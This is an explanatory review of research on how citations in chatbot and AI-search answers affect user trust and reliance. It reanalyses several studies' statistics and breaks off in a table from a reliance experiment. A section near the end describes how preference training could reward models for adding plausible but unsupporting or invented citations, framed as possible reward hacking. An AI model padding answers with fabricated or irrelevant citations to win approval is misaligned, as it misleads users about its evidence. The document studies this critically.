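# Citations in chatbot answers and user trust

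## How chatbots cite sources and what trust in an answer means

Chatbots and AI search engines often attach citations to their answers, as links or numbered markers that point to web pages. People report more trust in an answer when it has citations, though few check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) reported that trust was higher even when the citations were random ones taken from other users' questions.

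In a typical case, someone asks a chatbot how far away the Moon is, and it replies "about 384,400 kilometers", followed by a small 1 in brackets. The 1 looks the same whether it links to an astronomy page that gives the distance, a page about tides that never mentions it, or an address where no page has ever existed.

### Two ways of attaching a citation

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, can write an answer from what it learned in training, without consulting any web page. To add citations, a developer connects the model to a search engine, and the order of searching and writing matters.

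In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into one or more short queries, a search engine returns pages, and the text of those pages goes into the model's input together with the question. The model then writes an answer with markers that point to some of the pages. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced these steps in 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per question on average, got back about 43 pages and cited about four. Models differ in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

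In after-the-fact citation, the model writes its answer first, then a search engine looks for pages that match the text, and the system attaches the best matches. Ding and colleagues made the citations for their experiment this way, by sending each finished ChatGPT answer to Google and keeping the top results. Such a citation cannot show where the answer came from, because the model wrote the answer before the search found the page. A search for pages that resemble a sentence will also tend to find pages that agree with it, whether or not it is true.

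Searching first does not fully remove the problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and also receives a page naming it as the capital. The model can answer from training alone and add the page as a citation. Wallat and colleagues call this citation correct, because the page supports the statement, but not faithful, because the model did not use the page to produce it. In their experiments, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. This hardly matters to a reader who opens the Berlin page, but it matters more in law or medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader wants the answer to come from the source rather than just match a line in it.

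### How citations fail

A cited link can be dead because the page has gone offline, or the chatbot can invent a plausible address that never existed. A working link can lead to a page on another subject, or to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. Software can count dead and invented links by the thousand, but a person or another model has to compare the page with the claim to find out whether a relevant page supports it. A user who only glances at the address won't notice if it doesn't.

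In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published an early test of AI search tools, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3 gave 154 citations in 200 prompts that led to error pages.

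These figures apply to the narrow task of tracing a quotation to its article, though they are often repeated as the rate at which AI citations fail. The testers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would find within its first three results. They ran each query once and warned against extending the results to all models. The test did show that a tool could give a confident answer with a broken link. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

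Later counts of broken links are much lower. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, mostly from 2025, on research questions and found that 5 to 18 percent of the links did not open. The study counted a failed link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented, though the archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real. The highest rate came from a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report. Amani and colleagues, who sorted links into the same categories, found that only 1 to 2 percent were invented. The two studies used different questions and systems, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of progress, but both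 counts are far below 154 in 200. The fault also looks fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its own links, the share that failed fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent.

Missing support has been a more persistent problem. The European Broadcasting Union coordinated *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded four assistants' answers about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers, according to DW, the German broadcaster, which took part.

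The best 2026 figures concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and broke the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11 percent of the claims. They contradicted 4.1 percent, and their retrievable text did not address another 7 percent. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September, estimating that the pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction.

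A third test falls between these two. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran it at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that on 1,609 hard factual questions, 91 percent of overviews contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67 percent of individual claims. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

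Some of this spread comes from differences in how support was measured. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links pointed to, not with the whole page, which is a stricter test. Agnoli and colleagues used an open-source checker from the same company. In a sample of 100 statements, it disagreed with human coders on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support where the software did not. Their figure of 56.7 percent already corrects for that bias. The questions also differ, and trending searches are presumably easier to source than long medical questions. Probably about one claim in ten lacks support on popular topics, and perhaps two in five on health.

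A citation can also pass all these checks and still accompany a wrong answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories. One Hindi article said Indian sailors made up 7 percent of the world's merchant seafarers, but the answer returned was 10 to 12 percent, the figure on English pages about the subject. About a third of all errors in the test came from a page on the right topic that gave different details.

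### The quality of the pages

Researchers disagree on whether AI search picks less credible pages than ordinary search. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries, and found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. But Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cited were more credible than the other results on the first page. They attribute the conflict to measurement. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad credibility classes, while Xu and colleagues gave each site a numerical score, which distinguishes a careful newspaper from a careless one in the same class. That may be right, but the two teams also used different queries, in different places and years.

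The evidence on health suggests that overviews cite worse pages than ordinary search results do. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages behind each overview with the top five ordinary results, and the overviews' pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. The overviews also drew a larger share of their sources from commercial publishers such as WebMD and a smaller share from academic and government sites. Google's ordinary ranking has long favored official health sources, so it is a high standard for comparison.

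Other audits examined the kinds of sources that AI answers cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Vykopal and colleagues in which 71.4 to 86.3 percent of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Facebook and Reddit ranked second and fourth among the 5,380 sources in the Oumi test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the pages cited by four AI search engines through a detector of machine-written text, which flagged about 16 percent of them. Machine-written text can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes, so the figure does not measure how many sources were bad.

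Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility was largely independent of how faithfully the claim reflected it. Citing better pages would therefore not by itself fix unsupported claims. A reader who recognizes a respected source learns something about the page but very little about whether it contains the claim.

### Trust and reliance

In this research, trust means how much users say they believe an answer. Researchers measure it with a rating scale, such as the 1-to-10 slider Ding and colleagues used. Reliance means whether users adopt the answer as their own. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and appropriate reliance is adopting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Trust and reliance don't always rise together. Ding and colleagues cite earlier studies in which higher reported trust did not lead to more adoption.

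More trust in a chatbot can help or harm a reader, depending on whether the additional answers she accepts are right. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers without citations, eight right and two wrong, and a cautious reader accepts six of the right ones and rejects the rest. She has judged eight of the ten correctly, because she accepted six right answers and rejected both wrong ones. Now suppose that with citations she accepts two more. She will have judged all ten correctly if those two are right, but only six if they are wrong. Her trust ratings could rise by the same amount in either case, so researchers also need to record which answers were right to know whether the citations helped her.

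So the extra trust is warranted only if citations carry some information about which answers are right, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality when the citation next to them supported them, against 2.84 when no page the search had returned supported them. But a reader who does not open the link cannot tell whether the source supports the claim. Among the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, those that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8 percent of its responses and got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7 percent and got 93.7 percent right. Six systems are too few to rule out a relationship, but Agnoli and colleagues examined thousands of overviews and found no relation between how well the cited pages supported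 an overview and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria.

How accurate a chatbot needs to be depends on how much a wrong answer could harm the reader. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 percent of the time will be wrong on about one question in twenty. That error rate is acceptable for trivia but too high for drug doses.

### Anti-monitoring and social proof

Ding and colleagues drew on two older ideas to explain why citations might raise trust. One comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 work on trust between people. On their reading, to trust someone is to stop watching over them, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic instead of staying to watch the repair. They call this trust as anti-monitoring. On this view, checking a chatbot's citation is a form of monitoring, so we would expect the users who check to be those who distrust the answer.

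Their second prediction is that having the option to check raises trust, whether or not anyone uses it. Baier's idea, as they present it, concerns what people do once they trust. It supports this prediction only if people also take openness to inspection as a sign of reliability, as many seem to do with a mechanic who invites them into the workshop.

The other idea is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people take others' endorsement as a sign that something is right. Ding and colleagues treat a citation as such an endorsement, which predicts that the mere presence of a citation raises trust. The principle fits only loosely, because whoever wrote a cited web page has usually not seen or approved the chatbot's answer. It applies only if readers take the citation for an endorsement. Ding and colleagues expected five citations to raise trust more than one, and relevant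 citations to raise it more than random ones, although readers who never check the citations cannot tell relevant ones from random ones.

Both ideas predict higher ratings with citations than without, so that result alone doesn't show which is right. Only anti-monitoring makes a prediction about checking, which is that readers distrust an answer before they check it. A correlation between checking and low ratings would be consistent with that order, but equally consistent with readers looking at a link, finding it irrelevant and then rating the answer lower.

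## The Notre Dame experiment with random citations

On March 13, 2024, Ding and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, paid 303 people two dollars each to ask a chatbot ten questions and rate its answers. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Their paper, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, and trust fell when participants checked them. The data support both claims less firmly than the abstract suggests.

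### How the experiment worked

Participants saw a plain search box with the words "Ask any question" and typed whatever they liked. The site sent each question to GPT-4, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and cut the reply to three sentences if it was longer. Participants then rated their trust in the answer on the 1-to-10 slider, which started at 5, and they had to move it before continuing. Half of them finished the ten questions and a short survey about themselves within 17 minutes.

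The site randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one citation or five. A citation's web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over its number. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got citations the study calls valid, meaning they were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Nobody graded whether those pages supported the answer. The other 87 got random citations. The site ran the same search for them but displayed addresses it had found for earlier participants' questions, so a person asking about the Moon might get a link to a page about mortgages.

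Letting people ask their own questions made the task more natural, but every group rated a different set of answers. With about 100 people in each group, random assignment evens out such differences only roughly. The Google search also delayed the cited answers slightly, so they differed from the uncited ones in speed too. The delay was the same for valid and random citations.

The printed group sizes for zero, one and five citations are 108, 96 and 101, which add up to 305 instead of 303. The first number should probably be 106, because 197 of the 303 people saw citations. That also fits better with the 1,064 ratings from the group that saw none.

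### Ratings with zero, one and five citations

| Citations shown | Mean trust rating | Standard deviation | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 2.46 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 2.26 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 2.22 | 1,017 |

One citation raised the average rating by 0.37 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied, was about 2.4 points, so the gain was about 0.16 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. Participants already rated uncited answers 7.7 out of 10, which limited how much citations could raise the rating.

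Answers with five citations scored only 0.07 points higher than answers with one, and the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for generating text with evidence, cites the result as showing that more than one citation brings no additional trust. The test doesn't show that, because even on the study's own assumptions, the data are compatible with a further gain of up to about a quarter of a point.

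To separate the effect of having a citation from the effect of its relevance, Ding and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the rating when the others are held constant. It also included age, education, gender, race, politics, type of neighborhood and familiarity with ChatGPT. Having a citation added 0.394 points to the rating, and its being random took off 0.268. Both effects were statistically significant. In this main analysis, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so it is wrong to cite the experiment as evidence that relevance makes no difference to trust.

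### Random citations compared with none

The abstract describes the rise in trust as "a result that held true even when the citations were random." The obvious test is to compare trust in all the answers with random citations to trust in all the answers without citations. The paper does not report that comparison, but its other numbers allow two rough estimates.

One way to compare random citations with no citations is to add the two regression effects. Having a citation adds 0.394 points and the citation being random subtracts 0.268, so an answer with a random citation scores about 0.13 points higher than one without a citation.

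The other way starts from the average ratings. Answers with citations averaged 8.14, and about 44 percent of the people who saw citations got random ones. If those people's ratings were 0.268 points lower than the ratings from people who got valid citations, the averages must have been about 8.26 for valid citations and 7.99 for random ones. The average for random citations would then be about 0.26 points above the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

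The second estimate is twice the first, possibly because of how the researchers coded the data. The regression uses a variable that equals 1 for a random citation and 0 otherwise, but it is unclear how they coded people without citations. If those people all got 0, then 0.394 is the gain from a valid citation, and adding the two effects makes sense. However, 0.394 is well below the 0.52 gain for valid citations calculated from the averages, and very close to 0.41, the raw gap between all cited and all uncited answers. This could be explained if the site had labeled everyone "random" or "valid" in advance, including people who then saw no citations. In that case, the 0.268 is partly an average over people for whom the label changed nothing. The real penalty for random citations would probably be larger, and the gain from a random citation would fall somewhere between the two estimates.

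Both estimates are positive, but chance could more easily explain the smaller one. With this many ratings, and treating each as independent, the standard error of the comparison (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 0.11 points. Researchers usually want an effect about twice the standard error, and only the larger estimate, 0.26 points rather than 0.13, meets that threshold. It seems more likely than not that random citations raised ratings a little, but the published analysis does not establish it.

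Ding and colleagues have put their code and all the questions, answers and ratings online, so others could run the missing comparison. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis.

### Ten ratings from each person

A further statistical problem affects every result so far. The tests treat the 3,040 ratings as if they came from 3,040 different people, when they came from about 300. Some people give nearly everything a 9, while others rarely go above 6. Once we know how someone rated nine answers, we learn less from their tenth rating than from a new person's. Because each participant stayed in the same group throughout, one generous rater who happened to be in the one-citation group added ten high ratings to its average.

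Statisticians correct for this with a number called the design effect. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper about medical and social trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, gives it as

(n − 1)ρ + 1

Here n is the number of ratings per person, and ρ is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the result.

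The paper doesn't report ρ. If ρ is 0.3, then with ten ratings per person the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Its square root is about 1.9, so the standard errors should be nearly twice as large as the printed ones.

The gain from having a citation was 0.394 with a printed standard error of 0.0906, so t, the ratio of the effect to its standard error, was 4.3. After the correction, t falls to about 2.3, and the gain is still significant. For the penalty for random citations, t falls from 3.1 to about 1.6, which is too low to be significant.

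The ρ of 0.3 is only an assumption, and it affects which results are significant. The citation effect would stay significant for any ρ up to about 0.44, but the random penalty would stop being significant at about 0.16. For the penalty to stay significant, people would have to be fairly inconsistent in how generously they rate. At 0.3, the gain from random citations over none would also be insignificant by either estimate. The comparison of one citation with five would be much less informative, because the four extra citations could have added as much as the first.

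The lower average score for answers with random citations is also hard to explain from the way the site worked. Participants could tell a random citation from a valid one only by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. For these checks to explain the whole 0.268-point drop, random citations would have to lower the scores of checked answers by about 2.7 points. But the random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.7 points below the estimated average for valid citations, which accounts for perhaps a quarter of the drop.

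Someone who saw one irrelevant address might also have trusted later answers less without checking them. Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and did not find one. The rest of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups, either in the people or in what they asked. People may still care whether a source is relevant, but the experiment provides little evidence of how they react to an irrelevant one, because they never saw where the citations led for nine answers out of ten.

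### Whether checking lowers trust

The experiment counted participants as checking a citation if they moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address, even if they didn't open the page. By this measure, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) treat hovering as "light inspection" and clicking on a link as "deep verification," and they warn that mouse movements may not fully capture attention. A web address can show that a citation is irrelevant, such as a page about mortgages cited in an answer about the Moon, but it rarely shows more than that.

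Some of the checks may also have been accidental, since people could hover over a citation while moving the mouse to the slider. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. The longer list may have made people more curious, but it was also easier to hover over by accident. The number of checks did not fall over the ten questions, although the researchers had expected people to become less vigilant.

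The claim that checking lowers trust comes from a second regression, which used trust as one of the predictors of checking. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.058 fewer checks. The paper describes a check as a yes-or-no variable, but having a citation added 0.423 to the outcome, which is too much for such a variable, since people checked fewer than one in ten cited answers. The outcome was probably the number of times the mouse passed over a citation. If so, people would have hovered over citations about 0.3 more times for an answer they rated 4 than for one they rated 9.

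This is a correlation, which the anti-monitoring theory explains as distrust leading people to check. But the abstract reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations," which a reader could easily take to mean that checking caused the decrease. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) cites the experiment and another paper for the statement that users who verify mismatched sources report "sharply lower trust," but the experiment found no sharp drop.

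The paper's best evidence is against this. Ding and colleagues compared the ratings people gave for the three questions before they checked a citation with their ratings for the three questions after. They expected people who had seen a random citation to trust the chatbot less from then on. Ratings did not change significantly, whether the citation was valid or random. There were so few checks that the comparison could have missed a small drop. It also measures only the effect on later answers, so it doesn't show whether a random citation lowered the rating of the answer it was attached to.

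Ding and colleagues conclude that once people had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. Checked answers with random citations had an average trust score of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 38 percent of the time (p = 0.38). The comparison doesn't establish that checking removed the benefit of the citation, because participants chose which answers to check. If they chose the ones they already doubted, those answers would have scored low whatever the citation turned out to be, whereas the uncited group includes every answer, doubtful or not.

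A better test would show the web addresses of both valid and random citations to a randomly chosen half of participants and hide them from the rest, instead of letting participants choose whether to look. If seeing an irrelevant address lowers trust, the half that sees the addresses should rate random citations lower than the other half does. The two halves should give similar ratings if distrust leads people to check and the address itself makes no difference.

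### Limits of the experiment

Ding and colleagues measured trust with a single question, and they note that a fuller measure might give different results. All the participants came from Prolific, and people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than most. About 65 percent of the participants were white, and 257 of the 303 said they were familiar with ChatGPT. The answers participants read were at most three sentences long, much shorter than many chatbot answers today.

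Participants chose their own questions, which also affects what the ratings mean. They rated factual questions about 0.37 points higher than other questions, and political questions about 0.31 points higher. The researchers suggest that people may already have known the answers to many of the factual questions, and may have phrased the political ones to fit their own views. A person who already knows or agrees with an answer has little need for a citation, so citations might have a larger effect when the person is unsure. The paper does not report the citation effect separately for such questions.

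The most important limitation is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so participants may have placed the extra trust in correct answers, wrong ones or both. They also never had to decide whether to adopt an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether citations led anyone to accept a wrong one.

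## Other studies of ratings and preferences when references are wrong

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment than the one at Notre Dame, with 4,927 people chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected the data between March 20 and April 2, 2024. Every participant read answers to the same nine queries, which Li and Aral had copied from Google's AI search that January. Five queries were policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and four were ordinary searches, such as how often adults need vaccines.

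Li and Aral compared 814 people who saw answers without references with 785 who saw the same answers with clickable references. Both groups knew that AI had written the answers. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

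References raised the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Each gain is about 0.07 standard deviations, less than half the gain in the Notre Dame experiment.

As in the Notre Dame analysis, the printed standard errors don't account for each person giving several ratings. But Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem, shuffling the group assignments at random 500 times and counting how often a difference at least as large appeared. Both gains remained significant, but only narrowly, with p = 0.030 for trust and p = 0.044 for sharing.

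Those p-values imply that the true standard errors are about twice the printed ones, and that differences between people account for roughly 40 percent of the variation in ratings. If that share were slightly higher, at 44 percent, the Notre Dame gain from having a citation would stop being significant.

When Li and Aral analyzed each query separately, they found that references significantly increased trust for only three of the nine: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and government policy to fight inflation. The answer about inflation was partly wrong. It listed higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. This result is the experiment's most direct evidence that references can increase trust in a mistaken answer, but it comes from a single query.

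### One bad link among several

Li and Aral write in their abstract that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated." To test this, they made a second version of seven of the nine answers, replacing one reference in each. The replacement was a broken link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. They left out the answers on inflation and vaccines because Google's references for those were already faulty. Each person in the reference group saw the altered version of three answers, picked at random, and the original version of the other four.

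| Comparison | Change in trust (standard error) | Change in willingness to share (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| References instead of none | +0.091 (0.020) | +0.121 (0.029) |
| One invalid reference instead of all valid | −0.021 (0.014) | −0.008 (0.026) |
| Broken links only | −0.021 (0.017) | −0.024 (0.029) |
| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 (0.066) | +0.042 (0.089) |

An invalid reference caused no significant changes. People apparently did not notice one bad link among several, which is unsurprising because a broken link usually looks like any other until someone clicks it.

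The experiment does not show that wholly irrelevant references work as well as good ones, because nobody saw an answer in which Li and Aral had made every reference irrelevant. The evidence is weak even for a single irrelevant link, since it comes from only two answers and is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.14 points to a rise of 0.12. A drop of 0.14 would more than cancel the gain from having references.

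Aral and colleagues, including Li, still repeated the broader claim in 2026 without mentioning that the experiment had replaced only one reference per answer. They cited the experiment as a preprint, and no journal version appears to exist.

### Reading time and clicks

People who saw references spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks on each page. The click count covers the whole page, including the six ratings that everyone had to give, so it doesn't show how many people opened a link. If all the extra clicks were on references, people opened about one for every three answers. The extra time and clicks came mostly in the first few answers.

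An invalid reference did not significantly change either measure. Li and Aral reasoned that people would be most likely to notice a bad link in the first answer they read, when they were paying the most attention. People whose first answer contained a bad link rated that answer 0.028 points lower. But the standard error was 0.089, almost as large as the gain from references, so the test could easily have missed a real reaction.

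People spent about 1.1 seconds less on the page for each additional point in their trust rating, but clicked slightly more. Li and Aral suggest that people who trust an answer evaluate it less critically. The shorter time on the page fits that idea, but the extra clicks don't, and trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in either measure.

### Two smaller studies

One small study found that citations had no significant effect on either of its two measures of trust, which were 7-point ratings of a chatbot's competence and morality. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, researchers showed 66 American liberals and conservatives six screenshots of chatbot answers on divisive topics. They had told ChatGPT to answer as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican,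 with either three citations or none. Participants rated the chatbot 0.55 points higher for competence and 0.97 higher for morality when its answers agreed with their politics than when its answers challenged them.

With only 66 people, the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the 0.09 points in Li and Aral's experiment. The two results may also agree, since gun control, healthcare and immigration appeared in both studies and Li and Aral found no significant gain from references on any of the three. Citations may do little when people have already made up their minds. The study is evidence against the claim that citations always raise trust, but it doesn't show whether relevance matters, because it did not compare relevant citations with irrelevant ones.

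Sohn and colleagues varied the relevance of sources in a 2025 workshop study with six participants. Each participant answered obscure quiz questions with help from a chatbot and decided whether to adopt its answers. A button opened the source, which either supported the answer or was a working page on an unrelated subject. When participants opened the source, they adopted 58 percent of the answers with supporting sources and 16 percent of those with unrelated ones. This suggests that people care about relevance once they look at the source, although the sample is tiny.

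The researchers also added "I'm not sure" to half of the answers, which raised the share of sources that participants opened from 30 to 70 percent. In the full results, this hedging reduced adoption whether or not the source matched, although according to the abstract it had little effect when the source matched.

| Source | Adopted without hedging | Adopted with hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 63.3% | 56.7% |
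| Mismatched | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Each percentage is based on 60 answers, so hedging reduced the number of adoptions by four when the sources matched and by six when they didn't. A difference of two answers is far too small to show that hedging reduces adoption only when the sources don't match.

The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants adopted about 66 of the 120 answers with mismatched sources, but only about 10 of the 64 whose source they opened, so they must have adopted practically all of the other 56. By the same calculation, they adopted only about 62 percent of the answers whose matching sources they left unopened. It is odd that they adopted a higher share of the mismatched answers, because people who hadn't opened a source had little way of knowing whether it matched.

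### Votes on live systems

In the experiments above, people judged answers to questions that researchers had chosen. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people who asked their own questions on a public website. The site showed each person answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side and let them vote for the better one. It collected more than 12,000 votes between March 18 and May 8, 2025.

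To find out which features of an answer went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. With one added feature, it can be written as

log(P / (1 − P)) = (s_A − s_B) + β(x_A − x_B)

P is the probability that answer A beats answer B, s is the general strength of the system that wrote each answer, and x is the feature of interest, such as the number of citations. A positive β means answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the strength of their systems.

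The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209. If two systems were otherwise equally strong, a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalized scale would raise a system's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. The association was strongest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance.

Miroyan and colleagues then asked whether it mattered that the citations supported the answer. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient for the association with votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant association. They conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations."

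That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which the researchers describe as purely correlational. Longer answers also won more often, and they tend to contain more citations of every kind, so people may have been voting for fuller answers. The irrelevant citations also included pages on related subjects and pages whose content the answer got slightly wrong. These are much harder to spot than the random citations used at Notre Dame.

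Votes from researchers show the opposite pattern. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. The analysis controlled for differences in length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Drawing on a wider variety of sources raised an answer's chances by 1.8 points.

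In a second set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that PhD-level judges penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list at the end, a fault readers can see without opening a link. A preference for more citations is not universal, and the contrast with Search Arena may come from the voters' expertise or from the adjustments for length and content.

### How training could reward citing for show

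Companies use votes like these to train chatbots as well as to rank them. Usually, a developer first trains a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

If voters favor answers with more citations, whether or not the cited pages support the claims, a reward model trained on those votes will give a higher score for each extra citation. If its input includes only the text of the answer and not the linked pages, it can't distinguish a supporting citation from an irrelevant one that looks the same. The chatbot can then raise its score by adding any plausible link, which is easier than finding a page that supports the claim. Training would increase the number of citations without making them more accurate.

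*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) supports parts of this argument with evidence that preference training can change how a model cites. People chose which Wikipedia sentences most needed a citation, and training a model directly on those choices changed where it placed citations.

Older evidence also suggests that answers can appeal to people without being well supported. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI described an audit of AI search engines in which the statements that seemed most fluent and useful were less likely to draw on their citations. Training on those judgments of usefulness could therefore favor unsupported statements even if nobody counted the citations.

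But reward models don't always favor more citations. Hou and colleagues tested one called Skywork on the same scientific answers and found that an increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points. Whether a reward model rewards or penalizes citations depends on whose votes a developer uses to train it and what else it learns from them.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, seems to have come closest to measuring the whole effect. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it was meant to capture. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 versions of open language models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 percent before the models were trained to follow instructions and please users to 56.7 percent afterward. Asking for citations sharply increased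 invention in the models that had this training, but not in the original models.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, not on whether the sources existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a careless evaluator would reward the behavior, but not that such rewards caused it. Training also teaches models to do what users ask, which alone may lead them to invent citations when they don't know real ones. Naboulsi had predicted that training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, but the data did not show this.

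Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven." Settling the question would require comparing models trained with different rewards. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary votes and the other on votes combined with a check that each cited page supports its claim. If votes reward citations whether or not they support the claims, the copy trained on votes alone should produce more unsupported citations. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

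## Whether people accept wrong answers and check the sources

Trust ratings do not measure whether people accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving people right and wrong answers and recording which ones they adopted. Relevant sources made people less likely to adopt wrong answers, even though they also raised people's confidence.

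### Wrong answers with and without sources

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment in August 2024 with 308 US adults from Prolific. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot named Theta offered an answer to each. The researchers took the questions from two children's books of odd facts and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

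The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, half of them right and half wrong. Each reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity. All were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

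| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
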